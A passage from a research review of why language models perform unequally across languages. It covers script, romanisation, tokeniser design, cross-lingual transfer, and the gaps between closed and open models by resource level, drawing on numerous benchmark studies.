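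Serbian comes closest to an ideal test because people use both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets every day, and a simple rule converts one into the other. *Synthetic Dataset Creation and Fine-Tuning of Transformer Models for Question Answering* (2024) found that every model it tested answered questions better when trained and tested in Latin script than in Cyrillic. The largest difference was about 17 points, for a Serbian model called BERTić. The study attributes the differences mainly to the models having seen much less Cyrillic text in their original training. If that is right, the Serbian and Kazakh results follow the same pattern, with models doing better in whichever script had more text.

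*One Language, Two Scripts* (Karne, 2026) examined the internal activity of five Gemma 3 models rather than their answers, using sparse autoencoders, which break that activity into thousands of separate features. For each Serbian sentence, Karne divided the number of features active in both alphabets by the number active in either. This overlap averaged 0.58, compared with 0.54 for a sentence and its paraphrase in the same script and 0.28 for unrelated Serbian sentences. The overlap between alphabets rose from 0.50 in the smallest model to 0.65 in the largest. The test used only 30 sets of sentences, but it suggests that larger models represent the meaning of Serbian text in much the same way in both alphabets.

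This seems to conflict with *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, which found that models process native and romanised text largely separately. But that study also found that models translated romanised Russian almost as well as Cyrillic Russian, so separate processing does not have to mean worse performance.

### Romanised text

Romanised text is common in India. *Script Gap* (Khullar, Desai and colleagues, 2025) studied WhatsApp messages to a maternal health service, where 73% of the sampled Telugu messages were in Latin letters. The models had to sort messages into emergencies, non-emergencies and messages with too little information to tell.

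People who write in different scripts may also ask about different problems, so Khullar and colleagues ran a second test with matched content. They used GPT-4o to translate 453 health questions into five Indian languages and Nepali, in both the native script and Latin letters. Five models' scores, which combine missed cases with false alarms, were an average of 5.4 points lower on the romanised versions. Claude Sonnet 4.5's score was about 3 points lower.

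When GPT-4o converted the real romanised messages into native script, Qwen3-80B's score rose from 70.5 to 78.0 and GPT-4o's from 75.9 to 80.1. Both were then close to or above their scores on messages originally written in native script. GPT-4o may also have corrected spelling during the conversion, so the gain may not be due to script alone. Either way, converting messages is a simple fix for a health service.

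The gap between native script and Latin letters varies a lot from model to model. *VakyArth* (2026) tests whether models understand what people imply in everyday conversation. Across Hindi, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam, accuracy averaged 76.5% in native scripts and 70.6% in Latin letters. In Malayalam, Qwen3-32B scored 23.0 points higher in native script than in Latin letters, while Command-A scored slightly lower.

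Older models show a similar pattern. *The Belebele Benchmark* (2023) includes reading-comprehension questions in both native and romanised forms. Across four models, the average score for Arabic fell from 60.1% to 29.1% when romanised, close to the 25% expected from guessing, but the score for Hindi barely changed (47.3% and 47.8%). Hindi and Urdu, which are very similar in everyday speech, differed by only 0.6 points in their own scripts, but Hindi scored 9 points higher when both were romanised.

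Transliterating the text in a prompt has also had mixed results. *Exploring the Role of Transliteration in In-Context Learning for Low-resource Languages* (2024) tested it on models of up to 7 billion parameters. Replacing the original script with Latin letters made Llama 2 slightly better at finding names (66.8 to 67.9), which often look alike across languages, but lowered its score for identifying a text's topic from 37.2 to 21.6. Including both scripts raised Llama 2's topic score to 48.5 but made Mistral slightly worse.

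Inconsistent spelling makes "romanised" a loose category. Pant, Newpane and colleagues (2026), in *Adapting Small Language Models to Romanized Nepali*, compared three ways of romanising the same sentences. Under one of them, the Nepali words for "also" and "water" both become *pani*. Another uses capital letters to distinguish sounds, and converting its text to lower case saved 0.35 to 0.41 tokens per word. That is almost as much as the gap between the best and worst of the four tokenisers they tested (0.51).

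Their measurements also cast doubt on the popular explanation that models do poorly because their tokenisers split words into too many pieces. In *Benchmarking Linguistic Adaptation in Comparable-Sized LLMs* (Rimal and Rimal, 2026), three open models could not write romanised Nepali until they had extra training. Rimal and Rimal blamed Llama's difficulties on its tokeniser, but Pant and colleagues found that this tokeniser used 2.94 tokens per word, fewer than the other two models' tokenisers (3.00 and 3.30). Among the three smaller models that Pant and colleagues trained themselves, Gemma-2-2B had the fewest tokens per word and the worst results. Neither study includes Devanagari, so we can't tell from them how much the change of script lowers performance.

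Newer models can also have trouble staying in the requested script. *The Invisible Gap* (Sharma, 2026) evaluated four models on writing romanised Hindi, Telugu and Kannada. Gemini 2.5 Flash used native script in 16.9% of its Telugu answers, and Qwen3.5-35B answered only in English in 16.2% of Kannada cases.

### English in other letters

Researchers can also test models on English written in unfamiliar letters. *CyrillicQA* (Thureck and Rüdian, 2026) tested GPT-5.2 on 790 English questions, each with two possible answers, using ordinary spelling, the International Phonetic Alphabet (IPA) found in dictionaries, and Cyrillic letters.

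| Version | Characters per token | Tokens per prompt (approx.) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary spelling | 4.07 | 70 | 91.1 |
| IPA | 1.19 | 239 | 90.5 |
| Cyrillic | 2.14 | 122 | 82.9 |

The IPA version took more than three times as many tokens as ordinary English but scored almost as high. The Cyrillic version took about half as many tokens as the IPA version but scored 8 points below ordinary English, so the number of tokens does not explain the loss. Part of the loss probably comes from the conversion, because the Cyrillic spelling has no letter for either English *th* sound, so "myths" becomes *mits* and "the" becomes *da*. IPA keeps these sounds distinct and shares many letters with ordinary English. The questions come from a well-known public test, so GPT-5.2 may have seen them in training, which could have raised all three scores.

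Edman and colleagues' spelling and editing tests, which do not require a model to understand the text, also separate the effect of familiarity from that of fragmentation. The table compares Llama 3.3's scores on ordinary English, English written in Amharic characters and English as single bytes.

| Task | Ordinary (%) | Amharic characters (%) | Single bytes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a letter | 13.5 | 98.6 | 20.9 |
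| Insert a word | 96.6 | 97.1 | 1.4 |
| Average of all 12 tasks | 75.2 | 98.0 | 39.4 |

The Amharic version did far better than the single-byte version, although most of its characters take three tokens instead of one. Edman and colleagues explain that English rarely appears one byte at a time in training data, except in social media posts with spaced-out letters. Llama's answers reproduced the odd spacing and capitals of such posts.

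The reverse design keeps the script and changes the tokeniser. *Script Fragmentation and Format* (Bhowmik, Islam and colleagues, 2025) tested ten open models on the same questions in English and Bengali. Bengali words averaged 7.9 tokens with Llama 3's tokeniser and 4.0 with Mistral Small's. Yet Llama 3.3 70B scored 10 points lower in Bengali than in English, while Mistral Small scored 12.5 points lower. Llama is the larger model, which may explain its smaller gap. Across the study, tokens per word correlated only weakly with scores (−0.23).

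### Changing the script before training

All these comparisons use models that have already learned more from one form of text than from another. In *One Script Instead of Hundreds?*, Ebing, Keller and Glavaš (2026) removed that difference by training small models from scratch. For each language, they trained one model on text in its usual script and others on the same documents in Latin letters, each with its own tokeniser. Software romanised the text, so the spelling was consistent, and each model saw only one language.

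They compared two romanisation programs. URoman uses only plain letters, while UConv adds accents that preserve more distinctions. The table shows the change in average score, relative to the model trained on the usual script, over five tasks, including identifying a text's topic and finding names.

| Language | URoman (points) | UConv (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Arabic | +0.4 | 0.0 |
| Hindi | −0.3 | −0.1 |
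| Russian | −0.2 | +0.2 |
| Japanese | −3.2 | −1.3 |
| Chinese | −4.3 | −2.1 |

The differences for Arabic, Hindi and Russian are within the normal variation between training runs. Chinese and Japanese lose more because many of their characters sound the same and become identical in Latin letters. The models are tiny by current standards, with 149 million parameters, and they classify text instead of writing it. Still, this is the best evidence that an alphabet, abjad or abugida does not in itself make a language much harder for a model to learn.

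Script may matter more when a model learns several languages at once, because related languages can share tokens if they are written in the same script. *One Form to Transfer Them All* (2026) trained models with up to about a billion parameters on eight languages. The models trained on romanised text were best at applying what they had learned in one language to another, and their advantage grew with model size. But when models had first trained on ordinary text, further training on romanised text made them worse in languages they already covered.

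*RomanSetu* (2024) had more success introducing romanised text after a model's initial training. It continued training Llama 2, a mainly English model, on romanised text from languages that use non-Latin scripts. Romanised text used a quarter to half as many tokens per word as native script, and the model performed as well or better with it. Llama 2 had little ability in the native scripts to lose, which may explain the better outcome.

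### How large the effect is

When language and content are held fixed, a trained model usually scores an average of 2 to 8 points lower in its less familiar script. The loss ranges from nothing to more than 20 points for particular models and languages. Models usually did better in the native script for Indian languages, Cyrillic for Kazakh and Latin for Serbian, so the effect is not a general advantage of Latin letters.

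Most of the loss probably comes from differences in how much text a model has seen in each script and how consistently people spell it. When Ebing and colleagues trained models on equal amounts of consistently spelled text in each script, the loss almost disappeared for Arabic, Hindi and Russian. A lower benchmark average for "non-Latin" languages therefore can't be attributed to their scripts.

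## Training experiments that hold data or tokeniser fixed

Researchers who train their own models can change one factor, such as the amount of text in each language, the tokeniser, the vocabulary size or the model size, while keeping the others the same. This is the best way to separate the causes of unequal performance, but training is expensive, so most of the models are small.

Training sets with the same number of bytes can hold different amounts of content in different languages. OpenAI's greeting takes 82 bytes in English and 219 in Hindi, so Hindi has a byte premium of 219 / 82 = 2.7 on this sentence. If all text were like the greeting, a researcher would need 267 megabytes of Hindi to match the content of 100 megabytes of English. Matching the number of tokens wouldn't equalise the content either, because Hindi also has a token premium on the greeting.

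### Whether some languages are harder to learn

Shani, Reif and colleagues (2026), in *The Roots of Performance Disparity in Multilingual Language Models*, review the research on why models do worse in some languages. They attribute the gaps mainly to poor tokenisation and encoding, unequal amounts of data, and interference between languages that share a model, and rarely to the difficulty of a language itself. They conclude that gaps shrink when researchers equalise how text is split, how it is encoded and how much content the model sees.

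*Why do language models perform worse for morphologically complex languages?* (Arnett and Bergen, 2024), one of the main studies behind this conclusion, compares agglutinative and fusional languages. Agglutinative languages, such as Turkish, tend to add a separate ending for each grammatical feature, while fusional languages, such as Spanish, often combine several features in one ending.

Arnett and Bergen first confirmed that models do worse in agglutinative languages. They used 1,989 single-language models that Chang and colleagues had trained for *When Is Multilinguality a Curse?* (2023). The models covered 252 languages, had 4.6 to 29.5 million parameters, and were trained on 1 million to 1 billion tokens. At the same size and number of training tokens, models for agglutinative languages had higher perplexity. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely options a model is choosing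 between at each token, so lower is better.

Arnett and Bergen then examined the Goldfish models, another set of single-language models, whose developers had adjusted the amount of training text for byte premiums. Perplexity averaged 143.6 for agglutinative languages and 132.6 for fusional ones, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.077). They conclude that differences in the amount of data explain the gap and that neither kind of grammar is harder to learn.

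The result is too uncertain to support such a firm conclusion. A p-value of 0.077 implies a 95% confidence interval from about −1 to 23 points of perplexity, which includes a substantial disadvantage for agglutinative languages. (The paper's t statistic of 1.180 would give a p-value of about 0.24, so one of the two figures is probably a misprint.) The study also doesn't report the original gap in points, so we can't tell how much of it the adjustment removed.

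Poelman and colleagues objected that other things changed along with the adjustment. The vocabulary, for example, grew from 32,000 to 50,000 tokens. They also argued that perplexities in different languages are not comparable, even on translations of the same text. For example, a Spanish model might have a perplexity of 20 on *Sabe jugar al ajedrez*, while an English model has 22 on "Do you know how to play chess" and 18 on "Can you play chess". Both translations are correct, so the choice between them decides which model looks better.

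The study also gives little support to the part of Shani and colleagues' argument about how tokenisers split words. Arnett and Bergen found that tokenisers cut words between stem and ending more often in agglutinative languages (66.3%) than in fusional ones (53.3%), but this rate did not predict perplexity. Agglutinative languages needed 3.5% more tokens for the same content, but token counts did not predict perplexity either.

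However, their measure of where tokenisers cut words is crude. It gives a full score for splitting "gathered" into eight single letters, because one of the cuts falls before *-ed*. When Poelman and colleagues counted all the cuts, neither kind of language did consistently better. It is therefore still unclear whether better-placed cuts would help agglutinative languages. Shani and colleagues cite other studies in which splitting words into meaningful parts narrowed the gaps.

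Poelman and colleagues suggest that grammar could still make a language harder to predict. They counted how many different tokens appear next to a given token within words in European Parliament text. English averages 2.1 on their measure and Finnish 7.1, so a model of Finnish has more possible continuations to choose from. They did not test whether this explains differences between models.

Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025) ran the largest set of experiments, *ATLAS*, with 774 training runs on models of 10 million to 8 billion parameters. They measured loss, which is lower when a model predicts text better, in a way designed to depend less on the tokeniser. When they trained separate models for English, French, Russian, Chinese, Hindi and Swahili, loss fell at nearly the same rate in each language as they added text and parameters.

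The six languages use four scripts, so this supports the view that models benefit from more text in much the same way whatever the script. It does not show that the languages are equally easy, because parallel curves can lie at different heights. One language could need twice as much text as another to reach the same performance and still improve at the same rate.

### How languages help or hinder one another

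Most widely used models learn many languages at once, so their ability in one language also depends on the others. Chang and colleagues (2023), as summarised by Shani and colleagues, found that adding related languages helped low-resource languages, while adding distant languages hurt both low- and high-resource ones as the model ran short of capacity.

Longpre and colleagues turned this into a formula for the loss:

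loss = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

N is the number of parameters, and E, A, B, α and β are constants fitted to the experiments. D is the effective amount of text, which is the language's own text plus a fraction of the text in other languages. The three languages that most often appeared alongside it in training each have a separate weight. If Hindi's weight for Marathi were 0.3, for example, 10 billion tokens of Hindi would help a model learn Marathi as much as 3 billion tokens of Marathi.

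The formula explained 82% of the variation in loss on language combinations not used to fit it. A version that counted only the language's own text explained 64%. Resource tiers also count only a language's own data, so they leave out the help a language gets from others.

To measure how much one language helps another, Longpre and colleagues compared a single-language model with a model trained half on that language and half on a second one. The score is:

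transfer = (2 × d − t) / d

Here d is the number of tokens the single-language model trained on (42 billion), and t is the number the two-language model needed to predict the first language equally well. If the second language made no difference, the two-language model would need 84 billion tokens, half of them in the first language, and the score would be 0. If the two-language model needed only 63 billion, the score would be 0.5.

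After normalisation, the scores averaged −0.23 for pairs of languages with the same script and −0.39 for pairs with different scripts. On average, the second language hurt performance, but less when the two shared a script. A shared script made more difference than a shared language family, though both had a statistically clear effect. Longpre and colleagues suggest that languages with the same script help each other because they share tokens.

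These scores do not isolate the effect of script, because the researchers compared existing languages without changing how any of them is written. Languages that share a script often also share loanwords, history and subject matter. The researchers measured only 80 of the 1,444 pairs directly and estimated the rest from other training results. Hebrew is an exception to the script pattern, since it was among the five most helpful partners for 11 of 30 languages although few languages use its script. Urdu and Pashto are also exceptions, since both use forms of Arabic script yet had strongly negative scores with all the other languages.

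*One Form to Transfer Them All* provides better evidence that script matters here, because it changed the script. It found that transfer between languages was strongest when all the training text was romanised.

Longpre and colleagues also calculated how much model size and training text must grow as languages are added. To cover four times as many languages without getting worse at any of them, a model needs about 1.4 times as many parameters and 2.74 times as much text. That is 32% less text per language, because training on one language can improve performance in others. The calculation assumes that every language gets an equal share of the training text, which is far from true of most models.

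### Why token counts differ even with equal data

If tokenisers fragment some languages only because they were trained on too little text in them, training on equal amounts of text should produce equal token counts across languages. Arnett, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Explaining and Mitigating Crosslingual Tokenizer Inequities*. They trained about 7,000 monolingual tokenisers across 97 languages and compared those with the same vocabulary size and amount of training text.

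The number of tokens needed for the same content still varied widely between languages. Adjusting the training text for byte premiums made no clear difference (p = 0.54), so equal file sizes do not explain the variation. A larger vocabulary reduced the number of tokens overall but not the differences between languages.

Arnett and colleagues then looked for the causes, starting with regressions. The best predictor of token counts was how closely the tokeniser's training text resembled the test text, which explained 24% of the variation. But when they retrained tokenisers for seven languages on translations with the same content as English text, token counts fell by only about 1%. The translated text may not have raised the similarity much, so the experiment does not rule out an effect, but it does show why a strong predictor in a regression is not necessarily worth changing.

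Two other changes worked better. Giving each language its own vocabulary size reduced the variance in token counts between languages by about 85%. Allowing tokens to span several words also reduced the differences, because languages vary in how many spaces they use to express the same thing.

The rule that divides text into words before any merging can also cause fragmentation. Many tokenisers use a rule that keeps letters together, but Unicode doesn't class Devanagari vowel signs as letters. Such a rule cuts नाम ("name") into न, ा and म, which the tokeniser can then never merge. According to *Vowel Signs Are Not Letters* (2026), this sets a minimum of 4.67 tokens per word in Nepali, however much Nepali the tokeniser trains on. A rule that doesn't cut at vowel signs lowers the minimum to 1.14. This fragmentation comes from a design choice, not from a lack of Nepali text or an unavoidable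 feature of Devanagari.

Arnett and colleagues trained no language models and say they cannot draw conclusions about performance, so their study does not show that fewer tokens make a model more accurate. Shani and colleagues nevertheless cite it to support the claim that splitting words into tokens more consistently makes languages with large vocabularies easier for models.

*SEA-LION-v4.8* (2026), a report on a model for Southeast Asian languages, similarly claims more than its experiment shows. Its developers trained an existing model, Nemotron 3, on another 150 billion tokens but kept its tokeniser, which uses about five times as many tokens for Khmer, Lao and Tamil as their previous one. They conclude that more data cannot fully make up for inefficient tokenisation. This is true of token counts, which further training doesn't change. To show it for accuracy, they would need to train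 the same model with a better tokeniser and compare the two.

### Whether fairer tokenisers improve accuracy

Lee, Qorib and colleagues (2026), in *Equity with Efficiency*, made this kind of comparison. They trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on the same 100 million sentences in English and ten other languages used in Southeast Asia, changing the way the models handle text:

- **Ordinary byte-pair encoding** (BPE) is the baseline.
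- **Parity-aware BPE** chooses each merge to help the language that currently needs the most tokens.
- **MYTE** gives short codes to meaningful parts of words, such as stems and endings.
- **The Byte Latent Transformer** has no fixed vocabulary and groups bytes according to how predictable they are.

The table shows average results. The abugidas in it are the scripts of Burmese, Khmer, Lao, Tamil and Thai. The translation scores use BLEU, which measures how closely a system's wording matches a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100.

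| | Ordinary BPE | Parity-aware BPE | MYTE | Byte Latent Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token premium, Latin script | 1.30 | 1.26 | 1.19 | 2.36 |
| Token premium, abugidas | 2.18 | 1.22 | 1.32 | 3.38 |
| Tokens in the training text (billions) | 72 | 82 | 269 | 42 |
| Training time (hours) | 68 | 87 | 300 | 160 |
| Inference (%, chance 33) | 40.6 | 40.4 | 42.5 | 36.3 |
| Cause and effect (%, chance 50) | 61.0 | 58.7 | 54.9 | 53.3 |
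| Story endings (%, chance 50) | 57.2 | 56.7 | 50.6 | 56.5 |
| Translation from English | 13.4 | 11.4 | 14.8 | 10.8 |
| Translation into English | 12.8 | 12.2 | 13.8 | 11.7 |

Parity-aware BPE removed abugidas' disadvantage in token counts, so it is not built into those scripts. Part of the drop in their token premium relative to English probably comes from using more tokens for English, since the training text, which is 90% English, took 14% more tokens than with ordinary BPE.

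The more equal token counts did not make the models more accurate overall. On questions about cause and effect, parity-aware BPE scored below ordinary BPE in all six languages tested, including Thai and Tamil, which use abugidas. MYTE did better on inference and on BLEU, a measure of translation quality, but took more than four times as long to train as ordinary BPE. On chrF, another such measure, ordinary BPE was best at translating into English.

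The averages hide one possible benefit. The table shows BLEU scores for the five languages with the least text in the main training data.

| Language | Training sentences | From English, ordinary BPE | From English, parity-aware | Into English, ordinary BPE | Into English, parity-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tamil | 68,252 | 2.56 | 4.38 | 5.62 | 5.35 |
| Tagalog | 59,364 | 8.05 | 9.11 | 15.05 | 16.73 |
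| Burmese | 34,699 | 0.58 | 1.30 | 2.39 | 2.15 |
| Khmer | 28,295 | 1.45 | 2.56 | 3.13 | 2.10 |
| Lao | 9,998 | 0.82 | 2.01 | 3.77 | 2.47 |

With parity-aware BPE, translation from English was better for all five of these languages and worse for the five languages with more text. A fairer tokeniser may therefore help a model write in a language it has seen little of, even if it doesn't help the model understand that language. But most of these scores are so low that the translations would be useless with either tokeniser.

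The other tests provide little evidence about the smallest languages. None of the multiple-choice tests includes Khmer or Lao, and in Burmese all the scores Lee and colleagues report are close to chance. Their significance tests account only for the choice of test questions, not for differences between training runs. In *Preserving Morphemes* (2026), a study of Nepali tokenisers, the researchers trained every version three times, which was feasible because their models were small enough for a single graphics processor.

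### Small models and unequal text

The models in these experiments are far smaller than the ones most people use. A model with a few million parameters may struggle with fragmented words that a large model handles easily. Enevoldsen and colleagues found that resources mattered less in larger models, and Longpre and colleagues found that adding languages reduced performance less in larger models. The effects in these experiments may run in the same direction in large models, but their size will probably differ.

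Researchers also run out of text for the languages that matter most. Arnett and colleagues used 300 megabytes per language because one of their 97 languages had no more than that, and they left out languages with less. If researchers want to train longer on a small language, they have to repeat the text. Longpre and colleagues model the declining value of repetition with a formula:

effective text = U × [1 + (1 − e^(−λ(D/U − 1))) / λ]

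U is the amount of unique text, D is the total amount used in training, including repeats, and λ sets how quickly repeated text becomes less useful. If λ is 0.5 and a language has 1 billion tokens of text, training on that text four times is equivalent to training on 2.6 billion tokens of unique text. More repetition can never raise that figure above 3 billion. In the experiments, repetition slowed progress even for Hindi and Swahili, which have much more text than most languages.

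Languages with similar amounts of training data may still differ in the quality of that data. Before testing translation, Lee and colleagues trained their models further on translated sentence pairs, with 13 million pairs each for seven of the languages, including Tagalog and Tamil. These two languages also had similar amounts of text in the main training data. The model with ordinary BPE scored 15.1 when translating Tagalog into English, but 5.6 for Tamil into English. With parity-aware BPE, the scores were 16.7 and 5.4, so more equal token counts did not narrow the gap.

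This counts against the claim that gaps shrink once data and tokenisation are equal, but it does not show that Tamil is harder to learn. Tagalog shares the Latin script and many loanwords with English, and is related to Indonesian and Malay, which were also in the training data. The Tamil sentence pairs may also be of lower quality. They come from the NLLB collection, and Signoroni and Rychlý found that its Lombard pairs were almost entirely unusable.

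## Comparisons of closed and open models by resource level

Closed models usually score higher than open ones, and several studies report that their lead is larger in languages with fewer resources. On *DeepSEA*'s maths problems, for example, Gemini-3.7-Flash's lead over Gemma-3-27B was four times as large in the low-resource tier as in English. This comparison covers only one pair of models, so it does not establish that the pattern holds for closed models in general, or that being closed contributes to it.

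### A low tier with one language

Laskar and colleagues make the most direct claim that the gap between closed and open models grows as resources decrease. Their benchmark, MM-JudgeBench (April 2026), gives a model a question about an image and two answers, and the model has to pick the better one, so guessing would score 50%. The main test set has about 1,240 questions in each of 25 languages. The researchers paired three OpenAI models with three open Qwen3-VL models from Alibaba, and concluded that the gap is consistently largest for low-resource languages.

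Their scores for each language give the following average gaps, in percentage points. The first three columns of figures use their own tiers, and the last three use the Aya tiers.

| Pairing | High | Mid | Low (Kazakh) | High, Aya | Mid, Aya | Mid, Aya, without Kazakh |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 and Qwen3-VL-32B | 12.0 | 12.7 | 18.6 | 12.1 | 13.5 | 12.7 |
| GPT-5-Mini and Qwen3-VL-8B | 15.4 | 16.4 | 18.1 | 15.5 | 17.0 | 16.8 |
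| GPT-5-Nano and Qwen3-VL-4B | 11.2 | 11.2 | 13.9 | 11.1 | 11.8 | 11.5 |

Kazakh is the only language in Laskar and colleagues' low tier, so the largest gaps could reflect anything unusual about Kazakh. The researchers say that they follow the Aya scheme, but that scheme puts Kazakh in the mid tier and puts Korean, Turkish and Vietnamese, which they call mid-resource, in the high tier. With the Aya tiers, the test has no low-resource language, and GPT-5's lead grows by only 1.4 points from the high tier to the mid tier, or by 0.6 points without Kazakh.

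The gap between closed and open models also varies widely among languages in the same tier. Within Aya's mid tier, GPT-5's lead over Qwen3-VL-32B ranges from 11.1 points in Indonesian to 18.6 in Kazakh. In the GPT-5-Mini pairing, the gap is about the same in Greek (18.2) as in Kazakh (18.1).

Grouping languages by script does not explain the gaps any better. The Cyrillic group's average gap in the GPT-5 pairing is 13.5 points, but this combines Russian (10.4) and Ukrainian (11.6) with Kazakh, which has a larger gap. The "Devanagari" group has the same average, and half of it comes from Bengali, which does not use Devanagari.

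The Kazakh result looks reliable. From English to Kazakh, the study's seven closed models lost between 0 and 2.9 points, while the five open models that scored above 60% in English lost between 4.4 and 8.7. On another of the paper's test sets, GPT-5-Mini led Qwen3-VL-8B by 8.1 points in English and by 18.6 in Kazakh. When languages are grouped by the Aya tiers, the average gap on that test set was 9.3 points in the high tier and 11.8 in the mid tier. Without Kazakh, the mid-tier average was 10.7.

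MM-JudgeBench therefore provides good evidence that strong open models fall further behind in Kazakh, but only weak evidence of a general trend. The second test set also has large exceptions, with a gap of 13.2 points in Hindi, a high-tier language, and 7.4 in Indonesian, the smallest gap among the 25 languages.

### Where the gap grows

The strongest support comes from medicine. *HealMed* (2026) tested five closed models and nine others, three of them specialised in medicine, on 1,000 questions in each of nine languages. Two medical experts checked every translation. The study counts Thai, Swahili and Zulu as lower-resource languages. In these three, the closed models averaged between 79% and 84% on multiple-choice and inference questions, while none of the others averaged more than 60%.

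The table shows averages over the six tests of this kind, calculated from the study's full results.

| | English (%) | Thai (%) | Swahili (%) | Zulu (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joshi class | 5 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Average of the five closed models | 87.0 | 84.1 | 83.3 | 77.6 |
| Qwen3-32B, with reasoning | 81.8 | 80.0 | 65.6 | 30.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.4 | 73.7 | 58.9 | 47.6 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 70.8 | 65.4 | 61.3 | 49.8 |

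The closed models' lead over Qwen3-32B was 5 points in English, 18 in Swahili and 47 in Zulu. Gemma-3-27B trailed by more in English, but its gap grew less, from 16 points in English to 28 in Zulu. In Thai, the gaps were close to those in English. Swahili and Zulu are in the same Joshi class, yet Qwen's gap was nearly 30 points larger in Zulu, so the class indicates the direction of the trend but not its size.

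Part of the Zulu gap probably comes from the format of the model's answers rather than its medical knowledge. Without reasoning, Qwen3-32B scored 1.3% on one Zulu multiple-choice exam, where guessing would score about 20%. The prompt included an instruction, in Zulu, to reply with a single letter. A score that far below chance suggests that the model often failed to give an answer the scoring program could read. This is still a failure to handle Zulu, but a clearer prompt or a scoring program that accepts more answer formats might fix some of it.

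When *HealMed* had models write their own answers, another language model graded the answers from 1 to 5. DeepSeek-V3 scored slightly higher than GPT-5.4 in English (4.31 against 4.10) but much lower in Zulu (3.33 against 4.23). The Zulu grades are uncertain because the researchers compared the grading model with medical experts only in Chinese, Japanese and Thai. The grading model and the experts agreed poorly in Japanese.

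AI agents that use websites show a smaller version of the pattern. For *LOWAGENT*, Monjur, Nisar and colleagues (2026) built six websites, including a shop and a railway booking service, in English, Hindi, Bengali, Urdu and Amharic. Three closed and five open models attempted the same 450 text-based tasks in each language. The closed models led by an average of 41.9 points in English, 43 to 46 in Hindi, Bengali and Urdu, and 50.9 in Amharic. Monjur and colleagues call all four languages other than English low-resource, but in the Aya scheme Hindi is high, Bengali and Urdu are mid, and only Amharic is low.

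The result depends heavily on the models compared. The table shows how many points lower each model scored, on average, in the other four languages than in English.

| Model | Type | English score (%) | Average loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | closed | 86.4 | 4.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | closed | 85.3 | 10.0 |
| GPT-6 Luna | closed | 83.6 | 12.6 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | open | 64.2 | 18.3 |
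| Gemma3-27B | open | 52.9 | 13.0 |
| Gemma3-12B | open | 45.1 | 12.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | open | 40.9 | 18.7 |
| Gemma3-4B | open | 12.7 | 3.3 |

The gap between the closed and open model grew in 11 of the 15 possible pairs. It grew by 14 points between Gemini and GPT-OSS-20B, but by less than half a point between GPT-6 Luna and Gemma3-27B. Gemma3-4B's score dropped the least of all, because it completed so few tasks in English that its score could not fall much.

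Cookie notices and advertisements changed the ranking much more than language did. When the researchers added ones that an agent had to dismiss, Gemini's success rate fell from around 80% to below 20% in every language. GPT-OSS-20B lost about half its score, which would put it ahead of Gemini in English.

### Where the evidence does not show growth

*HumaniBench* (Raza, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on questions about news photographs in 11 languages. It states that the difference between high- and low-resource languages is even larger in some open models than in GPT-4o. Its two examples are Llama 3.2 11B, which fell 5.8 points from English to Tamil, and DeepSeek VL2, which fell 6.2, but GPT-4o fell more, by 6.5 points. Averaged over all the models, the gap between closed and open models was no larger in Tamil (7.0 points) than in English (7.4 points).

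These scores are weak evidence against the claim because they look odd. Phi-3.5 and Qwen-2.5-7B, models from different companies, have the same scores to one decimal place in nine of the 11 languages. Independent measurements would be very unlikely to agree so closely. The researchers also used GPT-4o to draft questions before experts revised them, which may have favoured that model.

Studies of African languages find large gaps between closed and open models. *IrokoBench* (2024) reports that GPT-4o scored 21.9 points higher in African languages than Gemma 2 27B, the best open model it tested. The updated version of *AfroBench* (2023), which covers 64 African languages and 15 tasks, puts the difference between the same two models at about 13 points. The choice of tasks therefore changes the gap by almost 9 points even with the same models. To show that the gap widens in lower-resource languages,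 a study needs to compare it with the same models' gap on the same tasks in English. Both models are also old by now.

The gap is smaller in *Nsanku* (2026), a newer test of translation for Ghanaian languages, where the best closed model averaged 26.9 and the best open model, Kimi K2, averaged 20.9. The paper describes this 6-point gap as narrowing compared with earlier evaluations. All the scores are low, however, and the paper suggests that they may partly depend on the Bible translations used as references. Siwu, for example, scored higher than the much more widely spoken Twi.

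### Other differences between closed and open models

Even where the gap between closed and open models grows, the cause may be something that closed models happen to have more of, most obviously size. Companies rarely publish the size of their closed models, while the open models in these studies are often small enough to run on one or a few graphics processors.

Enevoldsen and colleagues estimated how model size affected accuracy on maths problems they generated in 15 languages. Doubling the number of parameters multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 2.7, while doubling the amount of web text in a language multiplied them by about 1.3. Doubling a model's size therefore had about the same effect as multiplying the amount of text by 15. Because resources also mattered less in larger models, the gap between a large closed model and a small open one should widen as resources fall,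 even if being closed makes no difference.

The gap between two open models can also be wider in a lower-resource language. On the second test set of Laskar and colleagues, Qwen3-VL-32B led Qwen3-VL-8B by 2.7 points in English and 9.1 in Kazakh. On the main test set, however, it led by 6.7 points in English and only 3.5 in Kazakh, so the effect of size is not consistent. Size also does not explain why Qwen2.5-72B lost 26.8 points from the higher- to the lower-resource languages in *HealMed*, while the smaller Gemma-3-27B lost only 9.7.

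The amount of computation used for each answer also affects performance. In the same medical tests, Qwen3-32B scored 14 points higher in English and 29 points higher in Swahili with reasoning than without it. The weights were the same in both cases, so openness cannot explain why the gain was about twice as large in Swahili. A fair comparison needs to let closed and open models do similar amounts of reasoning. Monjur and colleagues tried to do this by using each model's lowest reasoning setting.

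Closed models in these studies are often newer as well. *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark of grammar and translation, compared models by release date. Average translation scores rose from 0.33 to 0.51 in low-resource languages, but only from 0.82 to 0.85 in high-resource ones. Closed models that are a year or two newer than the open ones will therefore tend to lead by more in low-resource languages. In the medical tests, GPT-5.4 and the two Claude models date from 2026, while DeepSeek-V3, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.3 date from 2024.

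Model age cannot explain the whole effect, though. OpenAI's closed o4-mini and the open Qwen3-32B are both reasoning models from 2025, yet o4-mini led by 5.7 points in English and 47.2 in Zulu.

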